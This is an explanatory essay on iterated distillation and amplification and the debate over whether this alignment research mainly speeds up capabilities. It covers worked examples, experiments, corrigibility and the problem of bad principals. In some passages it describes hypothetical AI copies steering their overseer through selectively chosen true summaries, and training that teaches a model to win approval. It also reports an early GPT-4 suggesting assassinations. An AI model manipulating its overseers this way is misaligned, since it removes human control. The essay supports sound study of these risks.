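# Alignment research that also makes AI more capable, and the dispute over amplification and distillation

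## How amplification and distillation work, and what dual use means here

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers or users intend, or what is good. Much more work goes into raising capabilities, meaning what a system can do at its best, whatever the purpose. The two overlap a good deal. A system that follows instructions closely is more useful, and a method for supervising harder tasks is usually also a method for training models to do them. Since at least 2018, researchers have argued about whether some alignment research does more to bring powerful AI closer than to make it safe.

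Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) was an early target of that complaint. Paul Christiano proposed this training scheme and was working at OpenAI when he published the first experiments with it. Amplification gets better answers than a model gives alone by calling it many times, using more computation, or having a human split up the task. Distillation trains a model to directly produce the answers of a slower or larger system. IDA alternates the two steps in the hope that the model becomes more capable while staying aligned.

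### The loop

Write H for a human and A[n] for the model after n rounds. In each round H answers questions with the help of many copies of A[n]: H breaks a question into pieces, hands the pieces to the copies, and puts their answers together. This combined system, Amplify(H, A[n]), is slow and expensive, but it should do better than either H or A[n] alone. The developers collect its answers and train a new model to give the same answers in one go:

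A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H then works with A[n+1], and the next round begins. H stays the same person throughout; only the assistants improve.

Ajeya Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (IDA), explains the method by analogy with AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero has a network that suggests moves and a search that uses the network many times to look ahead. The search finds better moves than the network alone, so the network is trained to predict what the search will choose, and the next search starts from a better network. IDA replaces the search with a person who delegates.

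In the simplest form of distillation, the model learns to copy the combined system's answers. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, reserves the name "imitative amplification" for this case. Developers can also have the combined system score the model's answers and train the model to earn high scores. One commenter on Cotra's post thought copying was safe and scoring was unsafe, because a model that pursues a score may find ways to get it that nobody wanted. The examples below use copying.

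### Three rounds of arithmetic

In one example, a model A[0] can only add two single digits and a carry, such as 7 + 5 + 1 = 13. H knows how to do column addition and multiplication but leaves every sum to the model. To keep the count simple, every number has three digits, with leading zeros where necessary.

In the first round, someone asks H to add 278 and 356. H sends A[0] the right-hand column (8 + 6 = 14), writes down 4 and carries 1. The middle column (7 + 5 + 1 = 13) gives 3, with 1 to carry, and the left-hand column (2 + 3 + 1) gives 6. H has the answer, 634, after three calls to A[0]. H and A[0] work through thousands of such sums, and the developers train A[1] on the questions and final answers, without the column-by-column work. If the training succeeds, A[1] can add three-digit numbers in a single call.

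In round two, the question is 150 × 5. H asks A[1] for 150 + 150, then 300 + 300, then 600 + 150, and gets 750 after three calls. Multiplying by any other single digit takes at most four additions. Distillation on many such products gives A[2], which multiplies by 5 in one call.

In round three, the problem is 6 × 125. Since 125 is 5 × 5 × 5, H asks A[2] for 6 × 5, then 30 × 5, then 150 × 5. H again makes three calls, and A[3] learns to multiply by 125 directly.

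One call to A[3] replaces three calls to A[2], which replace nine calls to A[1], which replace 27 single-digit sums. In general, if each amplified answer takes k calls, then after n rounds one call to the newest model replaces roughly kⁿ calls to the original. With ten calls per answer and six rounds, that is about a million calls.

The human's work multiplies too. A commenter on Cotra's post calculated that if H always uses two copies and A[0] is useless, A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 humans. With k copies, the figure is (kⁿ − 1)/(k − 1). In the arithmetic example, the figure is 13, because H plans once for the multiplication by 125, three times for a multiplication by 5 and nine times for an addition. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the hoped-for end product as an approximation to "an exponentially large team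 of copies of H".

Each round of amplification runs only one layer of calls, because the model has already learned to produce the answers that the layers below would give. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) call this a key property of the scheme in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. In their toy example, a model splits 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 and keeps splitting. Recursing all the way down on a large problem could take a number of calls that grows exponentially with the problem's size, so they want the model to learn the answers one level at a time.

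### Where the ideal count breaks down

The figure kⁿ is accurate only if each new model perfectly copies the slow system it is trained to imitate, and Evans and colleagues say this will not happen in general. For example, a small network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call even from correct examples, and in IDA it has only its own earlier answers to learn from. They think an imperfect copy can still be very useful. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, never distilled perfect play, but its network plays impressively by human standards.

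Suppose A[0] gets each single-digit sum right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent. Then all 27 sums inside one call to A[3] are right about 76% of the time. After six rounds, a call contains 729 sums, and the chance that all are right is below one in a thousand. These figures count only the original model's mistakes, and distillation adds more. Christiano and colleagues saw milder forms of both effects in their experiments. The distilled model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was copying, and the amplified system was slightly less accurate on problems one level deeper, because it needed several correct sub-answers at once.

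Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, ran an experiment close to the arithmetic example. They trained a language model of 582 million parameters on correct examples of adding numbers of up to six digits, then let it learn only from its own answers. In the amplification step, the model wrote out its reasoning as it cut a sum down by one digit at a time, guessed the full answer after each cut, and took the majority of its guesses. The next version learned to give that answer directly. The loop ran for 22 steps and reached 29-digit addition with over 98% accuracy before accumulated errors ended it, a failure Zhang and Parkes call "error avalanching". To delay this, they had the model solve many equivalent versions of each question and discarded answers that disagreed.

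Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, ran a simpler loop that didn't split problems. Their model answered problems slightly longer than the ones it knew, then trained on its answers. On addition with the digits in reverse order, it went from 16 digits to 100 with almost no loss of accuracy. On multiplication and maze pathfinding, errors accumulated and the loop failed until the researchers filtered the answers by length and majority vote.

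So the loop can run for many rounds, at least on tasks with one right answer, and how far it gets depends heavily on catching mistakes. Neither experiment involved a human after the start, and neither provides much evidence about drift in what a model is trying to do. Even a slight drift could compound, just as a wrong carry does in arithmetic. A majority vote would be a weak defence, since copies of one model are likely to share the drift.

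### What the proposal assumes

Cotra lists the properties that IDA seems to need. She calls them necessary and probably not sufficient.

1. Distillation preserves alignment. Starting from an aligned overseer, narrow and safe training techniques can produce a much faster model that behaves as the overseer would have, without losing anything important that the overseer values and without introducing misaligned optimisation.
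2. Amplification preserves alignment. Given an aligned model, there is some way of calling it many times over that reliably keeps misaligned optimisation out of the larger system.
3. Repeated amplification reaches arbitrarily high capability, at least when some human experts direct it.

The claim about capability depends on a large assumption about people. There must be a threshold of general ability above which a person with unlimited time and memory, and with assistants about as bright as themselves, could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. Some human experts must also be above that threshold.

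For a single round, Christiano and colleagues need much less: several copies of the model working together only have to do better than one. If ten copies do 10% better, that improvement can still be used for training, however inefficient the collaboration is. They point to human organisations, which often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives that copies of one model would not have. This argument is sensible for the next round but weaker for an unlimited series of rounds. Evans and colleagues call it a "strong" assumption that people can break every hard task into slightly easier ones.

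The 2018 experiments did not test that assumption. Christiano and colleagues trained models on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 nodes. Amplification performed nearly as well as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per puzzle to the source of the decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written algorithm, not a person, filled the role of H and supplied the decompositions. The result is good evidence that the loop can be stable when nobody supplies the right answers, but, as the researchers say, it gives no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

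Stuart Armstrong, in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), grants that A[n+1] could probably be as well-behaved as A[n] on the tasks A[n] already had. For IDA, "preserves" has to mean more than this, because A[n+1] takes on larger tasks with more options open to it. The distinction hardly matters in the arithmetic example, but it would matter for an assistant that goes from booking meetings to running a company.

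### Why a safe method had to be a strong one

The scheme is this ambitious because of a trade-off Cotra describes between capability and safety. Developers can reward a model for outcomes in the world and let it find its own way to achieve them. Such a model may far exceed human ability, but nobody knows how to write a reward that captures everything people care about, and a powerful system that optimises a slightly wrong reward could do terrible damage. Developers can instead train the model to imitate a human expert step by step, which is much safer but limits the model to roughly what the expert can do.

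Christiano did not want to settle for a safe but limited method, because developers face competition. If the safe method produces weaker or more expensive systems, companies and governments under pressure will build unsafe ones anyway, and the safe method will protect nobody. Agreements between developers might stop them from pursuing a small advantage, but probably not a large one. Christiano has estimated that a safe system would need to be about 90% as efficient as its unsafe alternatives. He hoped for a method people could use whenever they trained a system with deep learning.

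Cotra thinks it reasonable to expect that IDA agents, once running, will match conventionally trained ones in speed and cost, because the finished agent is also a trained model and differs only in how it was trained. She leaves open how much the training would cost. In the toy experiments, training took about twice the computation per question.

A method that meets this standard is also, unavoidably, a good way to build powerful AI. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper. They give two reasons for wanting to train models on tasks that no human can perform or judge. The first is that machine learning could then do new things, and the second is that people could specify complex goals better.

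### No purpose in the loop

In the pseudocode in Cotra's summary, the training procedure takes one input, H. AlphaGo Zero had an external goal, since the rules of Go determine who has won, but IDA does not. What counts as a good answer is implicit in how H splits questions and combines the results, which Christiano and colleagues say "usually involves both facts and value judgments".

One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. Copies of the model can estimate construction costs, waiting times and the number of people within reach of a stop. Someone still has to decide how much a shorter wait is worth and which risks the city should accept. The same training code would therefore produce different models depending on whether H cares most about poorer districts or about the budget.

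The same freedom also allows harmful purposes. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language announcement of the research, shows how a person might divide the job of defending a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. An H who wanted to break into the network could use almost the same list.

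A system's operators are the people who direct it and decide what it is used for. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. In arguments about AI, the word often refers to the more practical question of where an AI's values should come from. IDA leaves that question to the operators.

Christiano left ethics out on purpose. He wanted intent alignment, which means the AI tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not the operator wants something good. He also wanted corrigibility, which means the AI stays correctable and keeps the operator in control. A commenter on Armstrong's post summarised the reasoning as being that a model may learn to be helpful and correctable more easily than it learns human values, and that small errors may do less harm. The same commenter added that everything depends on the human, H, and that the scheme fails if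 H is a religious fanatic. Another commenter there objected that, because the scheme lacks ethics, work on IDA might contribute more to capabilities than to safety.

### Three meanings of "dual use"

Both sides of the argument call this sort of work "dual-use", and the term has at least three meanings in circulation.

The oldest sense of "dual use" applies to a single technology with good and bad applications. Nuclear technology can produce electricity or bombs, and software that designs medicines can design poisons. You can tell whether a technology is dual-use in this sense by looking only at the technology itself. IDA is, as the list of attacks on servers and routers shows.

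In AI alignment, "dual use" more often means research that advances both alignment and capabilities. IDA is also dual use in this sense, because the human guidance that is supposed to keep the model aligned also produces the training signal that makes it more capable. The worry is that even well-meaning developers will get powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them safe.

In its third sense, "dual use" describes a step that both good and bad later technologies depend on. Research on making models cope with unfamiliar inputs, for example, might be necessary both for an advanced system that people can trust and for one that escapes their control. Whether such research is worth doing then depends on what other researchers are about to do with it, so the same result could be helpful in one year and harmful in another. For IDA, the question is whether training models on their own amplified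 answers leads first to systems that operators can correct or to systems that they cannot. This question is less hypothetical than it was in 2018, because companies have since used close relatives of the IDA loop to train stronger commercial models.

Something can be dual-use in one of these senses but not another. A spam filter repurposed for censorship is dual-use in the nuclear sense, but it may do nothing to advance general capabilities. In the dispute over IDA, dual-use research means research whose results both help with safety and help people build dangerous AI faster. This is closest to the usual meaning in alignment circles, though the harm depends on what the research later makes possible.

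A capability externality is a capability gain that safety research produces as a side effect. The term comes from economics, where an externality is an effect on people outside a transaction, such as smoke from a factory. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give researchers a questionnaire for identifying such gains in their own work. Researchers explain how their project improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and say whether it helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. IDA would help with several of these goals.

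Differential development means choosing research so that protective technology arrives before the dangerous technology it guards against. The size of a project's capability externality matters only through its effect on that order. Suppose a dangerous kind of system is ten years away and the safeguard against it is eleven years away. A project that brings the safeguard forward by two years and the danger by six months has a capability externality, but the safeguard now arrives first, after nine years, and the danger arrives after nine and a half. If the same project brings the danger forward by eighteen months instead, the danger arrives after eight and a half years, still ahead of the safeguard.

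## The objection that amplification leaves ethics to its operators

The objection that IDA lacks ethics comes from a comment under Stuart Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*. The commenter had thought of IDA as a way for AI to learn human values while it became more capable, but reconsidered after reading Armstrong. People could apparently use the scheme to make AI more powerful "for any purpose", because it "encodes no solution to metaethics" and leaves its operators to settle that question implicitly. The commenter worried that research on IDA might advance capabilities more than safety, and became more opposed to it, even when researchers meant to use it for safety.

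The comment is short and hedged. Written out in full, the argument needs a step that the commenter left out:

1. People can use IDA to make AI more powerful for any purpose.
2. Nothing in IDA determines which purposes are good. The operators determine that, perhaps without noticing.
3. A method that makes AI more powerful without determining which purposes are good contributes more to capabilities than to safety.
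4. So research on IDA contributes more to capabilities than to safety.

The missing step is the third. Steps 1 and 2 claim that IDA is neutral about values, which Paul Christiano would mostly accept. Step 4 is a claim about the balance of its effects, which can go either way for a neutral method. A car's steering is neutral in this sense because it takes drivers wherever they want to go, even if they want to do harm. If people are already driving fast cars that nobody can steer, inventing steering mostly improves safety. But if nobody has built a fast car because nobody could control it, inventing steering may mostly lead people to build fast cars.

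To get from neutrality to the conclusion, the critic needs to know which problem is the bottleneck and what other people would build anyway.

### The size of each problem

Suppose powerful AI can lead to disaster in two ways. With probability m, the AI isn't trying to do what its operators want. If it is, there is still a probability b that the operators want something terrible, or come to want it. The total risk is m + (1 − m)b. If IDA works, it lowers m but doesn't directly affect b.

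Christiano and Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, disagreed in 2018 about how these risks compare. Christiano thought there was more than a one-in-three chance of AI well beyond human ability within 20 years (in subjective time), and that alignment failures would then destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value. Together, these estimates imply an expected loss of about 0.3% a year. He guessed that work on how society's values change would be about a tenth as cost-effective as alignment work. Dai put the risk that well-meaning AI corrupts human values above 20%, comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI.

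Very roughly, Christiano's view corresponds to m = 20% and b = 2%, for a total risk of 21.6%. Halving m lowers the total to 11.8%, while halving b lowers it only to 20.8%. Dai's view corresponds to 20% for both, for a total of 36%, and halving either one lowers it to 28%. So even on Dai's numbers, a method that only lowers m is well worth having, provided it does no harm elsewhere. But a method that halves m does more harm than good if it also raises b above about 29%. This could happen if more people use AI in dangerous ways because it is reliable, or if reliable AI arrives before institutions are ready for it.

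Dai and Christiano disagreed less about how to divide researchers between the two problems. Dai estimated that about 20 people were working full-time on AI motivation and none on value corruption, and argued that even a tenfold difference in risk would justify having at least two work on value corruption. Christiano was happy with a ratio of ten to one.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano explains that his 10% estimate covers only cases where people try to build an AI that does what they want but end up with one that isn't even trying to. It leaves out most of the other things people worry about.

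### What others would build anyway

Developers already have strong commercial reasons to make AI more useful. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments and charities on how to support alignment. It warns that work which mainly increases usefulness may only replace work that companies would have done anyway.

If companies would soon have built something like IDA anyway, the researchers who proposed it did little to speed up capabilities, but they may also deserve little credit for safety. Anyone who defends IDA on these grounds has to argue that companies would have found the powerful part of the method without the part that keeps operators in control. That is plausible, because AlphaGo Zero had already shown that a similar loop with no human judgement in it could produce a very strong Go player.

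Christiano accepts the standard behind the objection. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated note about funding, he asks for work that "advances AI alignment more than it advances AI in general". He and the commenter disagree about whether IDA meets that standard.

### Armstrong's doubt that the operators stay in charge

The commenter assumes that the operators will decide what the AI does, but Armstrong is less sure. After many rounds, H may face a problem far too big for one person, such as setting policy for the next few centuries. H then depends on copies of the model to summarise the evidence and predict what each policy would do. Armstrong compares this to a king with all-seeing ministers. The copies can lead H to almost any decision by choosing what to put in the summary, without saying anything false. A bias shared by all the copies would have the same effect, even if they didn't conspire.

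Armstrong objects that human preferences are "underdefined, contradictory, and manipulable". H will settle the contradictions by choosing, often more or less at random. An H who values friendship but never spells out what it involves might end up with a world where some empty ritual has replaced friendship.

Armstrong also describes how the loop could produce manipulation that nobody wanted. If H asks ten copies for a plan and stops the others as soon as one produces something acceptable, distillation trains the next model to come up with plans that H accepts quickly. After a few more rounds, the model may have become extremely good at winning H's approval, and H has only the same models to check it with.

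H can cause trouble too, even with good intentions. An H who doesn't trust whoever will direct the later, stronger models might use the current copies to find wording that steers those people. The next model would learn to do the same from H's example.

Armstrong concludes that IDA has no clear destination and takes "a random walk in the space of minds". That probably overstates the problem. The steps are not random, because H helps to produce the answers used in each round of training. H could also easily let all ten copies finish. Armstrong agrees that both examples are easy to patch, but he worries that people will keep finding new ones, with no principled way to tell when they have found them all.

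His critique supports the claim that IDA could be dangerous, but it is hard to reconcile with the comment's first premise. If the models end up manipulating H, operators lose control whether their values are good or bad, so those values matter little. IDA can serve "any purpose" only if it reliably does what its operators want, and that reliability is the safety property Christiano was trying to achieve. A partly reliable system might still be useful for long enough to do a lot of damage.

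### Christiano's separation of alignment from ethics

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defends intent alignment as a goal and treats working out what is right as a separate problem. If an AI buys apples because it mistakenly thinks its operator prefers them to oranges, Christiano counts its behaviour as aligned because it was trying to help. An aligned AI can make moral mistakes in the same way, and could even build an unaligned AI by accident.

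He preferred the narrow definition partly because he thought the problems it left out were much less urgent and would need quite different techniques. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described the division as motivation versus competence. He expected incompetence to cause mostly small problems, whereas a powerful system with a slightly wrong definition of its goal could do enormous harm.

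Dai objected that this definition treats some urgent problems as matters of competence, so people may ignore them. Two examples are helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. Christiano agreed that a definition shouldn't settle which research matters most, though he still thought motivation came first.

His narrow definition answers the charge that he overlooked something, but people still need a way to deal with ethics later and need to be in a position to use it.

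### Corrigibility as the safeguard

Corrigibility is meant to keep the operators in control. Dai raised it in a comment on Armstrong's post, along with the warning about a religious fanatic, because the summary of IDA that Armstrong relied on had left it out. Each model learns corrigibility from the human, H, and IDA's proponents hope that it will survive each round of amplification and distillation and that the models will correct any lapses.

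In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) uses "corrigible" more broadly than most writers, who often mean only that an AI lets people switch it off. His corrigible AI also helps people find out whether they built the right AI, clarify their preferences and stay in control of their resources. People can start with poor answers to ethical questions as long as they are able to improve them.

The case for corrigibility is that it makes an AI's errors about its overseer's values more likely to be corrected. An AI that pursues a slightly wrong version of those values for its own sake will prefer to build successors with the same wrong values, so the error persists. A corrigible AI may understand what the overseer wants equally poorly, but it can work out that the overseer would like it to understand better. It therefore tries to correct the error and to build successors that will do the same.

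Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction". Developers don't have to get the values exactly right, because a system that starts close enough should improve from there. He applies the argument to amplification too. The combined system's values may drift as it grows, but it will keep trying to correct the drift unless the drift is large enough to break corrigibility itself. If he is right, these corrections would counteract Armstrong's random walk.

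This depends on the models knowing what would keep H in control. Christiano thinks the basics are easy, since an AI doesn't need a precise model of someone's values to predict that they want the off button to work. He also expects recognising a misleading plan to be easier than inventing one. These points address crude deception well, but they are less convincing for Armstrong's king, whose ministers may say only true things. What H wants may depend on which true thing H hears first. If it depends on the AI's wording, it isn't clear what keeping H in control would mean.

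Armstrong told Dai that he had repeatedly tried and failed to make a strong form of corrigibility work, and that it didn't solve the inconsistency of human values. Christiano replied that he could see many possible concerns with his own use of the idea, but not why inconsistency in particular was a problem.

*Corrigibility* opens with a warning that it is "rambling", and its claims are tentative. Christiano gives roughly even odds that people can describe a clean concept of corrigibility in advance and that it will be important in analysing AI systems. He also grants that a model that has to learn corrigibility can fail to do so. Dai thought corrigibility might be as hard to learn as values, which would remove its whole advantage. Some later researchers who favour corrigibility doubt that training a model to satisfy people's immediate preferences is enough to produce it.

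Dai's remark about the fanatic concerns H, who trains the model and may not be the user who directs it afterwards. H has to set an example of helping the user while leaving the user in control. A fanatical H would pursue their own creed instead, and the model would learn to do the same. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing H carefully, but that doesn't address the risk of a fanatical user, because a perfectly corrigible model would keep the fanatic well informed and in charge.

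### How much philosophy an operator needs

Decent operators could also go wrong by misjudging hard ethical questions. *Is Metaethics Unnecessary Given Intent-Aligned AI?* argues that they don't have to answer those questions first. Its example is a superintelligent AI that carries out one command, "maximize ethical goodness", exactly as the user intended it. So much power may corrupt the user, but the AI will ignore the corruption because it follows the original intention. If asked when giving the command, the user would have said that being corrupted wouldn't change what "ethical goodness" means. The AI will also look for moral considerations missing from the user's incomplete ethical views, since the user meant to include those too.

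The essay assumes that the user is honest and has fairly ordinary, democratic views about ethics. It acknowledges that the user may instead be selfish or malicious, or that a weaker AI may already have driven everyone mad, so that the user sincerely wants to fill the universe with Coca-Cola.

The argument holds when an operator tells the AI to work out what is good, but few operators are likely to give that command. A company that trains an assistant mostly wants it to do what customers ask, and customers ask for advertisements and computer code. Mistakes about values can enter gradually through millions of such requests, even if no one ever asks the AI what is good.

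This is closer to Dai's worry. Well-meaning AI might give people new powers faster than their moral ideas can adapt, or invent entertainments they can't resist. It might produce wrong but very persuasive moral arguments because a user sincerely asked for help with ethics. Shah thought a well-motivated AI would see that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until people understood their values better. Dai replied that nobody can identify those actions without already knowing something about values. To someone who cares only about preventing suffering, almost any action other than trying to stop humanity from spreading into space might count as an irreversible loss.

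Christiano agreed that value corruption was a real problem. He also accepted that IDA could cause moral progress, which people can't automate, to fall behind other kinds of progress. He wanted an AI that could at least discuss this risk coherently with people and act reasonably given its limits. Dai answered that this also takes philosophical skill, since either the AI has to notice that it is out of its depth or the user has to notice and overrule it. Christiano granted that this might be hard but saw no reason to expect AI to be systematically overconfident.

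People disagree enormously about how much skill is enough. In one online discussion, a participant guessed that fewer than 100 people alive could become a quadrillion times more powerful and still have a better-than-even chance of avoiding irreversible catastrophe, and that the rest would get permanently stuck in some false belief. Another participant replied that more than 1% of people, or over 70 million, would let the world go on arguing and changing its mind as it does today. Neither had much evidence, and the first called the guess weakly held.

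If only 100 people are good enough to operate IDA safely, developers can't find one just by hiring someone thoughtful, and philosophy may well be the bottleneck. If 70 million are, ordinary care in choosing people would help a lot.

Dai's concern also gives the 2018 objection a better third premise. Useful, obedient AI might speed up technology more than moral philosophy, so that people gain power faster than they learn how to use it. The original argument made no such claim about relative speed. Christiano answered that splitting hard questions into smaller ones, as IDA does, might be a reasonable way to make AI better at philosophy. If so, research on IDA could help close the gap, though nobody had shown in 2018 that it would.

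### Bad principals

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gives the example of a misaligned AI that wants paperclips when humanity wants to flourish. In that case it hardly matters whether the AI was supposed to serve one operator or everybody, since nobody wants a universe full of paperclips. The distinction matters a lot when the operator wants something that would be terrible for everyone else.

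Better alignment helps an AI's principal, meaning whoever the AI is aligned with, even when that principal is bad. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem. One of their examples is a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance. Alignment makes the system more helpful to that government and also less likely to go catastrophically wrong, which removes a reason not to use it.

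For most commercial AI, the principal is the developer and the likely wrongdoer is a customer. Better alignment with the developer then reduces misuse, because the system is more likely to refuse harmful requests. Guest and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in two stages using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. The first stage made GPT-4 as helpful as possible. When a tester of that version pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field, with names and reasons. OpenAI then used the second stage to make the model less harmful, and there is no suggestion that OpenAI ever meant to release the early version.

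That early model is close to what the 2018 commenter feared, because it would help almost anyone with almost anything. OpenAI used the same neutral technique to make the model this helpful and later to restrain it. The restraint limits what customers can do with the model, but it doesn't protect anyone from the developer.

Guest and colleagues list four ways that alignment work could backfire, loosely ranked from the most harm they expect to the least. Alignment work that advances capabilities more than safeguards comes first and bad principals come last, so they are more worried about the second half of the commenter's complaint than the first. They think people can reduce the dangers enough for alignment work to be very beneficial overall. Their remedies for bad principals mostly involve government and security, such as licences for developers and limits on access to large computing clusters.

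Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has followed debates about existential risk for some 15 years, goes much further and argues that people can misuse every technical advance in AI safety. Someone can ask an obedient AI to help build an unsafe one, such as by writing its code. Tools for understanding how a model works inside also help developers build the next model faster. A truthful AI can answer questions for someone building something dangerous. Companies almost immediately use any improvement in getting AI to do what people want, so alignment research nearly always brings powerful AI closer.

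If Critch is right, the commenter's first premise is true of nearly all alignment research, so it can't be a special reason to avoid IDA. Switching to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, wouldn't solve the problem. Critch also rejects the assumption that faster progress is always more dangerous. If powerful AI comes too late, a huge stock of computing power may already exist, allowing it to advance very abruptly.

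He wants researchers to think about who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them. The advice is sensible but easier to follow for a tool that goes to one company than for a published training method. Once the pseudocode for IDA is public, anyone with enough computers and expertise can try it.

The operator doesn't have to be one person or company. A commenter on *Corrigibility* pointed out that if people can always overrule their AI, other AIs can't fully trust its promises. An AI that enforces a treaty between two sides couldn't be corrigible to either of them. Someone suggested in reply that the AI could answer to a court instead, but admitted that people would have to work out how to set up the court.

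### Whether built-in values would help

The objection also applies to methods with ethics built in, because somebody has to choose the ethics. Developers would make more of those choices in advance than they do with IDA. This is an improvement if the developers are wiser than the people who will use the system, but it also gives a few developers a great deal of influence over everyone else.

Other people can also remove the values that developers build in. Guest and colleagues cite research showing that anyone with a copy of a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can largely remove its safety features for a few hundred dollars on an ordinary computer. Training one of the most powerful models cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, so that person gets the capabilities almost free. Once the weights are out, built-in ethics therefore does little to limit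 what the research adds to capabilities. Developers can keep the weights private and offer the model over the internet, but users still find ways around the restrictions.

Christiano argues that if an AI accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in their values could make them adversaries. Leaving some ethical questions open may therefore be safer than building in answers that are nearly right.

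An exact copy of human values might not be the right target either. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that gives us reason to distrust them. A strong preference for one's own group, for example, might have spread because it helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it was justified. Dale and Saad think an approach to alignment must be able to handle such arguments to count as a complete solution. IDA would have trouble here too, because the model learns from H, who shares everyone else's evolutionary history.

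In 1600, many people thought slavery was proper, so an AI that enforced the accepted morality of the time would have helped preserve it. A corrigible AI would at least have let its operators change their minds, but some of those operators would have owned slaves.

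## Amplification and distillation as a way to train stronger models

The 2018 objection was partly a prediction that people would use IDA to make AI more powerful for whatever purpose they liked. In 2025 a start-up did something close to that and called its method IDA. Larger developers also train models on answers that earlier versions reached with extra computation. But most of this work grew out of game-playing programs and ordinary machine learning, and would probably have happened without Christiano's proposal.

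### The same loop in board games

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) used a form of the loop to learn board games and called it expert iteration. As in Cotra's account of AlphaGo Zero, a fast neural network (the "apprentice") learns to predict the moves of a slower tree search (the "expert"), which uses the apprentice's predictions as it plays out thousands of possible continuations. The search is the amplification step, and training the apprentice to predict its moves is the distillation step.

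They tested this on Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A search guided by a trained apprentice won 97% of its games against the same search without one, even though using the apprentice halved its speed. By comparison, an unguided search with twice as many simulated games won only 56% against the original unguided search. Later in training, apprentices that didn't search at all comfortably outplayed the full search from earlier rounds. The finished program also won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion that used hand-coded knowledge of Hex.

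Anthony and colleagues say the speed of learning depends on how much better the expert is than the current apprentice and how closely the new apprentice matches the expert. The network has nothing to learn if the search adds nothing, and it loses the gain before the next round if it copies the search badly. The same two limits apply to IDA.

DeepMind developed the method independently for AlphaGo Zero, using roughly 100,000 times as much computation in training. The program started with random play and never saw a human game. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. They attribute its strength partly to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Neither program had a human overseer.

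### Christiano's comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* on 19 October 2017, one day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. He called the program "a nice proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy". He was interested in how it learned, which was by repeatedly applying a procedure that improved its play rather than by maximising a reward directly. This moves the program towards the point where the procedure no longer changes its play. If someone found a procedure that made a model more capable and kept it aligned, the same loop could apply it repeatedly.

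Christiano thought the loop's safety depended on the amplification step. He thought tree search would be a bad choice outside games, because a search that pursues a simple goal in the real world will find whatever achieves that goal best, even if nobody wanted it. Letting a model think for longer might be safer, provided the model was already close to aligned.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post, pointed to a weakness in the analogy. Every game of Go has a winner, even if both players are terrible, and the result keeps the network from drifting away from reality, but a model trained on answers assembled from its own answers has no such check. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of his motivation for the 2018 experiments.

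### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted to know whether the loop would still work without wins and losses to measure performance. In one of their five puzzles, the model must work out where one of 64 items ends up after, say, 40 shuffles, each of which rearranges the items in the same way. The stand-in for the human asks the model where the item is after 20 shuffles, then where an item starting from that place would be after 20 more. The only information given to the system is where a single shuffle sends each item.

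At first the model answers at random, so its help is useless. It starts by learning the few answers that the stand-in can reach alone. Those answers make slightly longer questions solvable, and the model learns to answer those next. The researchers started with 8 items and made the puzzle harder each time the model could predict at least 85% of its training answers. They also ran the helpers on an average of the model's recent versions, because early tests suggested that this made training steadier.

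A second network learned from examples to imitate how the stand-in split questions and combined the results. This network then did most of the splitting, which reduced the number of queries to the stand-in. So even in the original design, a model did most of the overseer's work. If the overseer were a real person, their judgement would reach the final model mainly through the second network's imitation of it.

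The loop's success on all five puzzles goes some way towards answering Steiner, though only for puzzles where every split was valid.

The experiments did little for capabilities. OpenAI presented the work as "an AI safety technique" and explained that each puzzle had a direct solution, which the researchers pretended not to know. They aimed to match the results of ordinary training while using less information, and the company planned to use real people later. Nobody would have paid for the resulting models, and in 2018 there were better ways to build a stronger commercial system.

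### Language models that learn from their own reasoning

Language models made the loop useful for much more than games and puzzles, because they can write out their reasoning before they answer. Reasoning first often gives better answers than replying at once, so it can serve as amplification, and the model can then train on what it wrote.

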